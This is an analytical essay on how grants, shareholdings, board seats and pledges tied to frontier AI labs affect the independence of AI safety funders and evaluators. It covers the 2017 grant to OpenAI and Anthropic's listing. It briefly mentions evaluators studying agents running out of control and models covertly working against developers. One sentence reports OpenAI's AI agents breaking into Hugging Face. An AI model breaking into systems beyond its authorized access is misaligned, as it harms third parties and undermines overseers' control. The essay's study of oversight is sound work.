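# How ties to frontier AI labs affect the safety community's independence and advocacy

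## The safety community, the labs and what independence means

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, evaluators and advocates whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Over roughly the past decade, its members have funded, founded, staffed, advised and owned shares in the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Much of the community now tries to act as a check on them by testing their models, publicizing their failures or campaigning for them to slow down. People inside the community, as well as its opponents, disagree about whether it can do this while holding a stake in the labs.

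A tie is anything that gives a person or organization a reason to care about a lab's success or goodwill, such as a grant, a shareholding, a job, a marriage or an invitation to test an unreleased model.

### The main actors

The largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, which has no staff of its own. They work closely with Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker they co-founded that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving is the biggest funder of AI safety work, and its own largest funder is Good Ventures, according to GiveWell, the charity evaluator where it began as a project. Another major funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is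 backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter investigation, puts that funding at $150 million since 2019. Longview Philanthropy advises other wealthy donors. The UK government's AI Security Institute both makes grants and tests models.

These funders support research groups such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI. They also support evaluators, which test models or review a lab's safety claims from outside. The best-known evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and SaferAI rates how well the labs manage risk. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and the Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy.

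The safety community and the labs are not clearly separate. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta alongside METR and Redwood as organizations doing AI safety work. Many people in both groups also came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the movement's influence on the field as heavy.

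The safety community's support for the labs grew out of the same worry that now drives its criticism. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. Four years later, seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. The founders argued that studying the dangers of frontier models required having such models. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the safety community, rich sympathizers invested, and for most of the next five years the company counted the community among its closest allies. In the autumn of 2026, some prominent members publicly broke with Anthropic, just as its stock market listing was expected to bring many new donations from its staff. Meanwhile, frontier companies committed in September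 2026 to giving outside evaluators access like that of an employee, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### Conflict of interest, bias and capture

People arguing about ties to the labs often use "conflict of interest", "bias" and "capture" as synonyms, but they shouldn't. A restaurant inspector has a conflict of interest if her brother owns a café she inspects. She is biased if she passes his kitchen despite a warm fridge, when she would fail any other kitchen for it. The inspectorate has been captured if it never closes a local restaurant because the local restaurants pay its whole budget and would stop if it closed one of them.

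The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgement that ought to serve a primary one, such as patients' health. Secondary interests include money, but also career, recognition and favours to friends and family. Most are legitimate. *Principles* explains that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure, without assuming that it corrupts more. A conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so identifying one is a judgement about a person's situation, not their character.

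The committee argued that most people affected by a decision can't tell whether it was a good one, and that the experts who can may find out only after the damage is done. This was its answer to people with conflicts of interest, who tend to say that outsiders should look at their actual decisions. The argument is stronger when the damage would be a catastrophe.

Political scientists define capture more strictly than most people do in conversation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the word only when an industry intentionally and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. When capture is weak, the industry's influence makes the regulator less useful, but the public is still better off having it. Capture is strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the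 regulator.

In debates about AI safety, "capture" usually has a looser meaning. A body is captured if its job is to check a company and it can no longer act against that company's interests, whether or not the company planned it. This meaning suits a field where funders, evaluators and lab staff are often old friends, because capture can happen there without anyone intending it. But the accusation also becomes much easier to make, because intent is the hardest element to prove and the looser meaning doesn't require it.

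### Independence is an ability

An organization is independent of a lab if it could publish a finding that hurts the lab, or a funder with a stake in the lab, and survive. It can be independent without ever publishing such a finding. A lack of independence can go unnoticed for years, because an evaluator that could not have reported anything alarming will publish much the same reassuring document as one that found nothing alarming.

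Auditing in other industries has long been based on independence. The NTIA, a US government agency, called independence foundational to auditing and warned that companies may go easier on themselves than an outsider would. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, mostly lists conditions that protect evaluators' ability to publish bad news. Under these conditions, a lab should not own or govern an evaluator working inside it, do other significant business with that evaluator, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding secure enough to outlast an unflattering result.

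*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies a different standard. Bak-Coleman, who studies industry influence on technology research, thinks independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free of undue influence. The test comes from METR's conflict policy, under which staff imagine publishing every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable person would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests applying the test with oil companies in place of AI companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" in place of the funders.

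An evaluator can fail this test and still be able to publish whatever it likes. SaferAI has taken money that traces back to an early Anthropic investor, and it has downgraded Anthropic anyway. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* grants that the downgrades count for something but concludes that "the arrangement is the problem, not the output." That is right about public trust but only half right about the ability to publish. A group that has published a damaging finding has shown that it could, at least on that occasion and given what it stood to lose. A lowered rating doesn't show whether the same group could publish something that threatened the lab's survival.

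### What a claim of harm has to prove

Someone who believes that ties to the labs have cost the world something needs to establish three things:

1. A tie exists.
2. The tie changes what someone says or does.
3. The change makes outcomes worse.

Carpenter and Moss set a similar standard for proving capture. They require an account of the public interest that others can contest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They complain that scholars in their own field stop short of this standard. If a father and son argued bitterly days before the father was murdered, the police would want to talk to the son, but no court would convict him on the argument alone. Their best historical example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new commission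 regulating railroads would come round to "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

In a post on X, Bass (2026) traced grants outward from the Anthropic stock in Good Ventures' portfolio and claimed that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll" and cannot be trusted to assess the company. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Its published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list ends with "many others." Even if every link in Bass's diagram were correct, the tie would be rather indirect. Bass cites no METR finding that was softer than the evidence warranted.

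A more careful critic can make the same jump. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) tells an invented story about Raggedy Andy, who founds an AI company with his sister on their father's investment, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation group with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries about losing the job and any future invitation if his report is unfavorable, so he writes a favorable one. The story fairly shows how one person can have several conflicts of interest at once. But it proves the second link, from conflicts to a biased report, only because the storyteller knows what Andy is thinking, and nobody can know that about a real evaluator.

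METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the danger of AI agents running out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected the project. It let companies drop out silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions.

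That is about as strong as evidence for the second link gets. The third link is still uncertain because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and some might have refused under harsher terms. A gentler report on four labs could easily be more valuable than a blunt one on two, in which case this is at worst something like weak capture. But because companies could withdraw silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth one started and then left, which might have been the most important fact.

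Some people and groups with such ties do criticize labs openly. Bak-Coleman presents Guidelight, a group that sets safety standards for AI companies, as a typical product of the revolving door, since its chief executive once worked at OpenAI. Its other co-founder, Steven Adler, also formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. But harshness toward a former employer's main rival is weak evidence of independence from that employer. The Center for AI Safety is a better example. It got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Just before Anthropic's listing, the center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement attacking the company for racing to build the self-improving AI that the company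 itself warns about. So it is false that nobody with such ties can criticize a lab, but a few exceptions don't refute the weaker claim that ties make criticism rarer or milder.

Institutions need not wait for proof of all three links before acting. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because the second link is so hard to observe, and the National Academies committee justified them by risk alone. Evidence of the first link is enough to support a demand for disclosure or recusal, but an accusation that the ties softened a report or delayed a policy requires evidence of all three.

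### Four reasons for silence

When a safety organization with ties to a lab rarely criticizes it, outsiders can't tell why. Someone may have silenced the organization, or it may be censoring itself. Its funders may have picked it because it was never going to object. Or it may have thought carefully and concluded that the lab is mostly right.

Silencing usually leaves written evidence, such as a non-disclosure agreement, an approval clause, a threat or a deleted passage. METR's earlier arrangements with companies required it to submit certain reports for their approval, and the 2026 pilot dropped that requirement for the public report. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker case from social media. Four Meta employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children and that its lawyers had advised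 researchers against collecting more, and they gave the US Congress internal documents to support the allegation. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

Self-censorship leaves much less evidence, and what it leaves is usually indirect, because an admission like METR's is unusual. Possible signs are that people say harsher things in private or in anonymous surveys than under their own names, that early drafts contain criticisms missing from the published version, or that people speak up once they no longer need the lab's goodwill.

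Funders can shift a field by choosing whom to support, even if no researcher changes a word. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) explains how this happens through what philosophers of science call industrial selection. Scientists already differ in their methods and questions, and some methods tend to give results that an industry likes. The industry funds the scientists who use those methods, without interfering in their work. These scientists then publish more, win promotion and train students, so the balance of the whole field shifts even though every paper is honest. In the safety community, a foundation or a hiring committee could have the same effect without meaning to. Detecting it requires comparing successful applicants with rejected ones, or comparing the topics of work done with and without industry ties. A study along these lines, *Industry Influence in High-Profile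 Social Media Research* (2026), measured how common industry ties were among authors and how far companies invested in particular researchers. It also found that industry-linked work leaned toward certain topics.

People with ties to a lab may also side with it simply because they agree with it, a possibility that suspicious readers tend to forget. Carpenter, in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), notes that an agency's decisions may match an industry's wishes simply because the public's interest and the industry's coincide. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 and published a long essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), explaining his reasoning and his views on whether people worried about AI safety should work at such companies at all. The essay is some evidence of sincerity, because it gives his reasons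 at length and readers can check them against what he wrote before he had the job. He also disclosed that he showed it to communications staff at both organizations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Readers who suspect self-censorship will see that as support for their suspicion, and the essay alone can't show whether they are right.

The most useful test of whether a tie suppresses criticism is what people say after it ends. Those held back by a contract or fear should become more critical, while those who agreed all along should not change. Departures are hard to interpret, though. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and was addressing protesters outside its headquarters by November, but people who quit in protest have usually changed their minds before they leave, so their new frankness may reflect a new opinion. The test also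 can't separate selection from agreement, because a person whom a funder selected for a friendly view sincerely holds it. Telling the two apart requires looking at everyone who might have had the grant or the job.

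## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit founded in 2015. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. The funder published its reasons for the grant and disclosed its personal connections at the time, so outsiders can examine much of this case, though not all of it.

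### Why a safety funder wanted a board seat

Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's value to come from its seat on OpenAI's board. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected general support for OpenAI to do some good on its own, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership." Good Ventures gave the same reason in its record of the grant. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing unrestricted funding together with a formal role in OpenAI's governance.

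A few organizations were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, and employed some of the best researchers in the field. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. It thought safety research would look more legitimate and offer better careers if such organizations did it themselves. It also guessed that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Since nobody could plan ten years ahead with much confidence, closeness to a leading lab seemed a better use of the money than any one line of research.

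Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had not always agreed. When OpenAI launched, it emphasized distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy suspected that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreements, though it expected some to emerge. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for basic research, early study of policy problems, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

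Open Philanthropy expected readers to find the size of the OpenAI grant surprising. It was eight times the $3.75 million over three years that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended that same year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk.

### The relationships behind the grant

Near the bottom of the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

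By Open Philanthropy's own account, connections like these influenced its decision. It had settled on OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It also expected a productive partnership partly because of informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's. It talked to other labs and to safety organizations before deciding, but it did not explain which advisers had recommended what, or whether Amodei and Christiano had stayed out of the decision.

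Sarah Constantin, commenting on a blog post about the grant in April 2017, wrote that it looked like nepotism from the outside. She didn't object to finding opportunities through friends, but she thought a friend should get an interview rather than simply be handed the job, and Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of OpenAI with the alternatives. Another commenter, a friend of Dario Amodei's, replied that the other major labs belonged to companies or governments and could not take donations. That is a decent explanation of why the money went to OpenAI and not DeepMind, but not of why a board seat at any lab was a better use of the money than more safety research elsewhere. Advisers employed by a lab were least likely to be neutral on that second question.

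Five months after announcing the grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and took most of the old ones off its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explained that its thinking about what was important to share had evolved, and that some disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It left up a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant. The OpenAI disclosure stayed up. Staff investigating a grant still had to report relevant relationships internally to whoever would approve it. Open Philanthropy refused to rule out grants to people its staff knew, because it thought it would then miss some of its best opportunities.

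The privacy concern is plausible, since the OpenAI page publicly disclosed who lived with whom. But until August 2017, a reader who found no disclosure on a grant page had some reason to think there was no close relationship, and the change removed that reason for every later grant. Internal reporting also works best when the person with the relationships is junior to the person deciding, and in the OpenAI case the person with the relationships ran the organization. No public evidence links the policy change to the argument over OpenAI.

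### Hoffman's objection

Constantin was commenting on Ben Hoffman's post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which mainly criticized OpenAI itself. Hoffman argued that DeepMind had held a comfortable lead, so it could have slowed down to check its work near a dangerous threshold. In his view, OpenAI threatened that lead by becoming a credible rival, and by publishing its results it made it easier for more rivals to appear, some of them less careful. But Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case, the harm was that OpenAI would take up money, talent and much of Karnofsky's time that could have gone to the harder long-term problem.

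Christiano replied in the comments, speaking only for himself. He thought adding one more well-intentioned group was nearly as likely to help coordination as to hurt it. In his view, someone who believed Google and DeepMind might act destructively would hardly leave the field to them just because an extra competitor is bad in general. He also thought the openness of 2017 would make little difference later, when computing hardware and skilled researchers would be scarce. He conceded that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time. Other commenters objected that Hoffman had the field wrong, because Facebook, Google Brain and others were already competing. Their objection is fair, and it weakens the claim that OpenAI started a race between two labs.

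Hoffman worried less about nepotism than about a strategy of giving money to whoever already had the most in order to influence them. The smaller MIRI grant, he wrote, had involved just as many conflicts of interest. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) developed this worry into the argument that bears most directly on independence. OpenAI's founders had announced a billion dollars in pledges, so the $30 million grant was only about 3 percent of its eventual funding. Hoffman reasoned that an organization selling a board seat for so little must be getting something besides money, which he thought was an endorsement. He predicted that in a year's time a newcomer would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI as part of its safety program, and also funding MIRI and the other safety groups. Since none of those groups had spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems, the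 newcomer would take their silence for a consensus.

The 3 percent figure is weak because, as one commenter pointed out, it counts pledges rather than cash. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million during OpenAI's early years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, so a $30 million grant was probably significant to OpenAI. Hoffman had anticipated this point, arguing that if the grant was large enough to matter, Open Philanthropy had substantially scaled up an organization whose mission he thought increased the risk. If the money did not speed OpenAI up, then OpenAI wanted the endorsement, which he also disliked.

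Commenters also doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Later critics have sided with Hoffman, arguing that the grant helped make OpenAI a respectable employer for people worried about AI risk, and that their work there, some of it on making models more capable, was worth much more than $30 million. This is plausible, but the grant's effect is hard to separate from the pull of OpenAI's own success. Christiano and Amodei were already working there before the grant.

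### What the seat bought

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply after three years. It listed questions for these reviews, such as whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities in concrete ways, but it does not seem to have published any answers. The public defence of the grant rests on remarks by two people who have reason to hope it was a good decision.

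Karnofsky discussed the grant in a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled that its purpose was to help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development." He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, and called the question highly debatable. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He said the board seat in particular had benefits, but did not name any. By then his wife had co-founded a competitor of OpenAI, so his family's interests, if anything, gave him a reason to criticize OpenAI, though his reputation as a grantmaker gave him a reason to defend the grant.

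Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, was a little more specific in online comments written by the spring of 2024. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz wasn't sure what more he could legally share, and added that it is hard to show what any one director changes. That is true of boards in general, and it is a reason to be wary of paying $30 million for a result that nobody will be able to check. Constantin had complained about this in 2017, when she wrote that all the positive influence would happen behind closed doors.

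OpenAI had been investing little in alignment when the grant began, but it did some influential alignment work while Karnofsky was a director. Christiano led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and contributed to the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their output. Karnofsky's weekly visits may have helped. But Christiano and Amodei had already co-written a paper on AI safety before Karnofsky arrived, and they may have needed no help from the board.

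Karnofsky's position was most awkward around the time Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Amodei and other researchers asked the board to push out Sam Altman, the chief executive, and quit after they failed, according to New York Times reporting that Willison quotes in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Karnofsky, who had joined the board to watch over safety and governance, was a director at the time, and Amodei was the brother of his fiancée (or perhaps by then his wife). There seems to be no public account of what Karnofsky did or whether he stepped aside.

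The family tie that gave Karnofsky a reason to think well of OpenAI in 2017 also gave him a reason to favour its new rival by 2021. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* records that he resigned from the board that fall, citing the potential conflict. Helen Toner, who had once worked for him at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board on September 8. Whether he had any part in choosing her is guesswork.

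In November 2023 the board, which included Toner, fired Altman, but he was soon back in charge. Toner resigned and later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). The firing counts as a success or failure of the 2017 grant only if the grant led to Toner's appointment, which nobody has shown. Toner (2023) also denied that the directors were trying to slow OpenAI's work and wrote that the decision was about their ability to supervise the company. The episode shows that a board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive and fail to keep him out, which makes a single seat look less valuable than it did in 2017.

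Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, which reads almost like a reply to Hoffman, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." The foundation announced at the same time that he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters in his job as a government adviser. Open Philanthropy announced no such recusal for him or Amodei in 2017. Outsiders cannot judge Karnofsky's years on the board by the standard Christiano now proposes.

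### From the tie to a harm

Nobody disputes that the ties existed, because the funder published them. The open questions are whether friendship influenced the grant and whether the grant then influenced what people said about OpenAI.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that personal ties biased the decision to make the grant. Open Philanthropy took advice from OpenAI employees and treated personal closeness as an advantage. Yet its strategy of getting close to the leading labs would have pointed to OpenAI anyway, because DeepMind could not take a donation. If the advisers also shaped that strategy, it is not evidence of impartiality. Showing bias would require knowing whether a funder with the same concerns but no friends at OpenAI would have rejected the deal or asked for more in return.

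There is less evidence about the grant's effect on speech. OpenAI staff reviewed the grant page, the most detailed public account of the grant, before Open Philanthropy published it, though this may have been ordinary courtesy. Moskovitz's legal caution is firmer evidence of an effect, because a funder without a board seat would have had no board business to keep confidential and could have said publicly what it thought its $30 million had achieved. But confidentiality is a normal duty of directors, and it is very different from suppressing criticism. Hoffman's prediction about silence was more serious. Confirming it would require an example of a safety group withholding a criticism of OpenAI to keep Open Philanthropy's goodwill, and none has emerged in the long argument over this grant.

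How much harm the grant did depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Moskovitz reread messages from the period, talked to Karnofsky, and concluded that OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm earlier than 2019. Alternatively, the original donors might have given more. On this view, the grant did not speed up AI development and may have slowed it. This counters the claim that Open Philanthropy brought OpenAI into existence, but Hoffman never claimed that. It is a weaker response to the claim that the extra $30 million bought researchers and experiments in the meantime. Whether the grant did more good than harm depends partly on whether it sped up AI development, and Moskovitz did not share the messages he based his judgement on.

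Documents that could settle much of this probably exist, including those messages, OpenAI's board minutes from 2017 to 2021, and whatever Open Philanthropy wrote when it assessed the partnership after three years.

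## Shares in AI companies held by safety donors and funders

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017 through a grant, so it made no money when OpenAI later became valuable. Some of the safety community's richest donors instead bought shares in Anthropic. Unlike a grant, which ends once the recipient has spent it, a shareholding lasts until the owner sells, and the better the lab does, the more the owner stands to lose from anything that slows it down.

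### The early investors

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried was then a leading donor to effective altruist causes, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he ran, later paid $500 million for non-voting shares in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, shares from that stake sold for $884 million in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), and the money went to FTX's customers.

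Tallinn has explained online that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He doubts that refusing to invest would have slowed Anthropic down, because prominent AI founders raise money easily and venture capitalists would probably have invested instead. He concedes that being able to point to sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. By his account, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the best-known call for a pause in 2023, follows a similar investment policy. His giving depends on cryptocurrency prices as well as on Anthropic.

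Moskovitz used to attend Anthropic's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He and Cari Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times story excerpted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake is worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit that holds it.

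### The stake attributed to Good Ventures

The figure people usually quote for this stake comes from the same hostile post on X in which Bass accused METR of being on Anthropic's payroll. Bass claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares, that their value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months, and that they make up most of the foundation's portfolio.

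The foundation's tax returns are the obvious place to check Bass's claims. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page shows total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, but that was before the couple moved their shares, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claims. The next year's return should be more useful, because private foundations have to report their investments. Kindora, a site that summarizes foundation filings, draws on a later return but doesn't list the holdings. For now, the $7.7 billion figure and the name of the nonprofit are a critic's unconfirmed claims.

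The claims are believable, though. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1 trillion in its last private round before the listing, so a fifteenfold rise is roughly what one would expect. If Good Ventures does hold the shares, and its other assets are still worth what they were in June 2024, a $7.7 billion stake would be about 49 percent of its total assets, and more at the listing price.

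If the shares are in Good Ventures, the couple can't take the money back, but they are both directors of the foundation and would still help decide how to spend it. The transfer would remove their personal profit but not the conflict of interest, because people can care a lot about the size of a charitable budget, especially if they have spent fifteen years building the organizations that depend on it.

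### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. The table shows the value of the charitable commitments at that price, based mainly on figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The employee figure is based on a TechCrunch estimate.

| Commitment | Size | Value at $83 a share | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
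| Co-founders' pledge | 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | Within a year of the listing, some after about 180 days |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company | About $70 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employee pledges and company match | About half of staff take part | About $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, adding three for every share from a longer-serving employee and one for every share from a newer employee. A longer-serving employee who pledges 1,000 shares therefore produces a gift of 4,000, worth $332,000 at the listing price. Because the company gives the match in stock, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a fall in the share price would reduce the value of the whole gift by the same proportion.

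Employees have a good tax reason to donate shares instead of selling them and donating the cash. In the United States, a donor can deduct the full market value of the shares and never pays tax on the gain. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill calls this a double benefit in UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. The same rules encourage donors to hold the stock until they give it away.

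Many will give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that specializes in running such accounts. The donor gives up the shares permanently, takes the tax deduction at once, and recommends grants from the account later, with no legal deadline. The donor can no longer profit from the shares personally, but the amount available for grants still depends on Anthropic's share price until the fund sells them.

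Nobody can sell much yet because of the lock-up, an agreement that stops shareholders from selling for a set time after a listing so that a rush of sales doesn't sink the price. For most holders it lasts up to 180 days, or until mid-May 2027, and could end sooner after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year. Until their lock-up ends, employees who want to give can't spread their risk. If an employee's gift was entirely in Anthropic stock, campaigning for a pause this winter would mean campaigning for something that would reduce the gift's value.

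The founders' pledge is the largest commitment and the least certain. In its listing documents, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders have not decided on recipients, amounts or timing. Any founder could change their mind after a divorce, a dispute with the safety community or a fall in the share price. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe," though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

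A promise like this may influence potential recipients more than a gift would. A charity that already has its money risks only the next grant by annoying the donor. But while $112 billion has no named recipients, every group that might get some of it has a reason not to annoy the founders, including many that will never receive anything. There is no public case of a founder threatening to withhold money from a critic, but this kind of caution could spread without such threats.

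Anthropic's founders would lose little power by giving away their shares. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they together control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a special share. Each founder keeps a say in that vote while holding just 2 percent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Giving away 98 percent of a stake would therefore leave a founder with far less to lose financially from a pause, without reducing their power to resist one.

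Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright. Its board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported is the listing price. If the shares rose 50 percent, to $124.50, and the board added the 2 percent, the fund would grow from about $70 billion to about $148 billion. Anyone hoping for a grant from the fund would therefore have even more reason than an ordinary shareholder to want the price to rise.

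### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has a similar but simpler problem. In its October 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new for-profit company, a stake worth around $130 billion at the time. The foundation can also acquire more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and is supposed to ensure that the company puts safety first. If it forced OpenAI to hold back a dangerous model, it would be cutting its own budget for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. As one of the foundation's directors, Christiano now shares responsibility for both overseeing OpenAI's safety and funding this work. Safety donors who own Anthropic stock, by contrast, are not responsible for supervising Anthropic.

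### Forty billion dollars a year

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger estimated that if donors spent 10 percent of the money each year, they would spend about $40 billion annually, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

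The $40 billion estimate depends heavily on the assumed annual spending rate of 10 percent, though people often repeat it as if donors had promised the money. Good Ventures spent just under 5 percent of its assets in the year to June 2024, and at 5 percent Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion. Donor-advised funds could pay out nothing for years. Berger told Smith that "we have basically no idea" how much of the new money would reach Coefficient Giving, because the donors are a collection of individuals.

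The projection also covers every cause, from malaria to shrimp welfare. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, nonetheless argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations," meaning that its budget will follow the labs' share prices. That overstates the current situation. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, before either company had listed, and the $36 million grant to Redwood Research that Stan discusses dates from that year. But AI safety is a small field, and even 2 percent of $40 billion would give it $800 million a year, more than twenty grants the size of Redwood's. Stan could easily be right in a few years.

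Critics tend to miss that owning shares in one lab can be a reason to be hard on its rivals, as well as a reason to go easy on that lab. In Stan's example, OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If Redwood's main funder depends on Anthropic shares, Redwood has an indirect interest in the success of OpenAI's closest rival.

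### What a pause would cost a shareholding foundation

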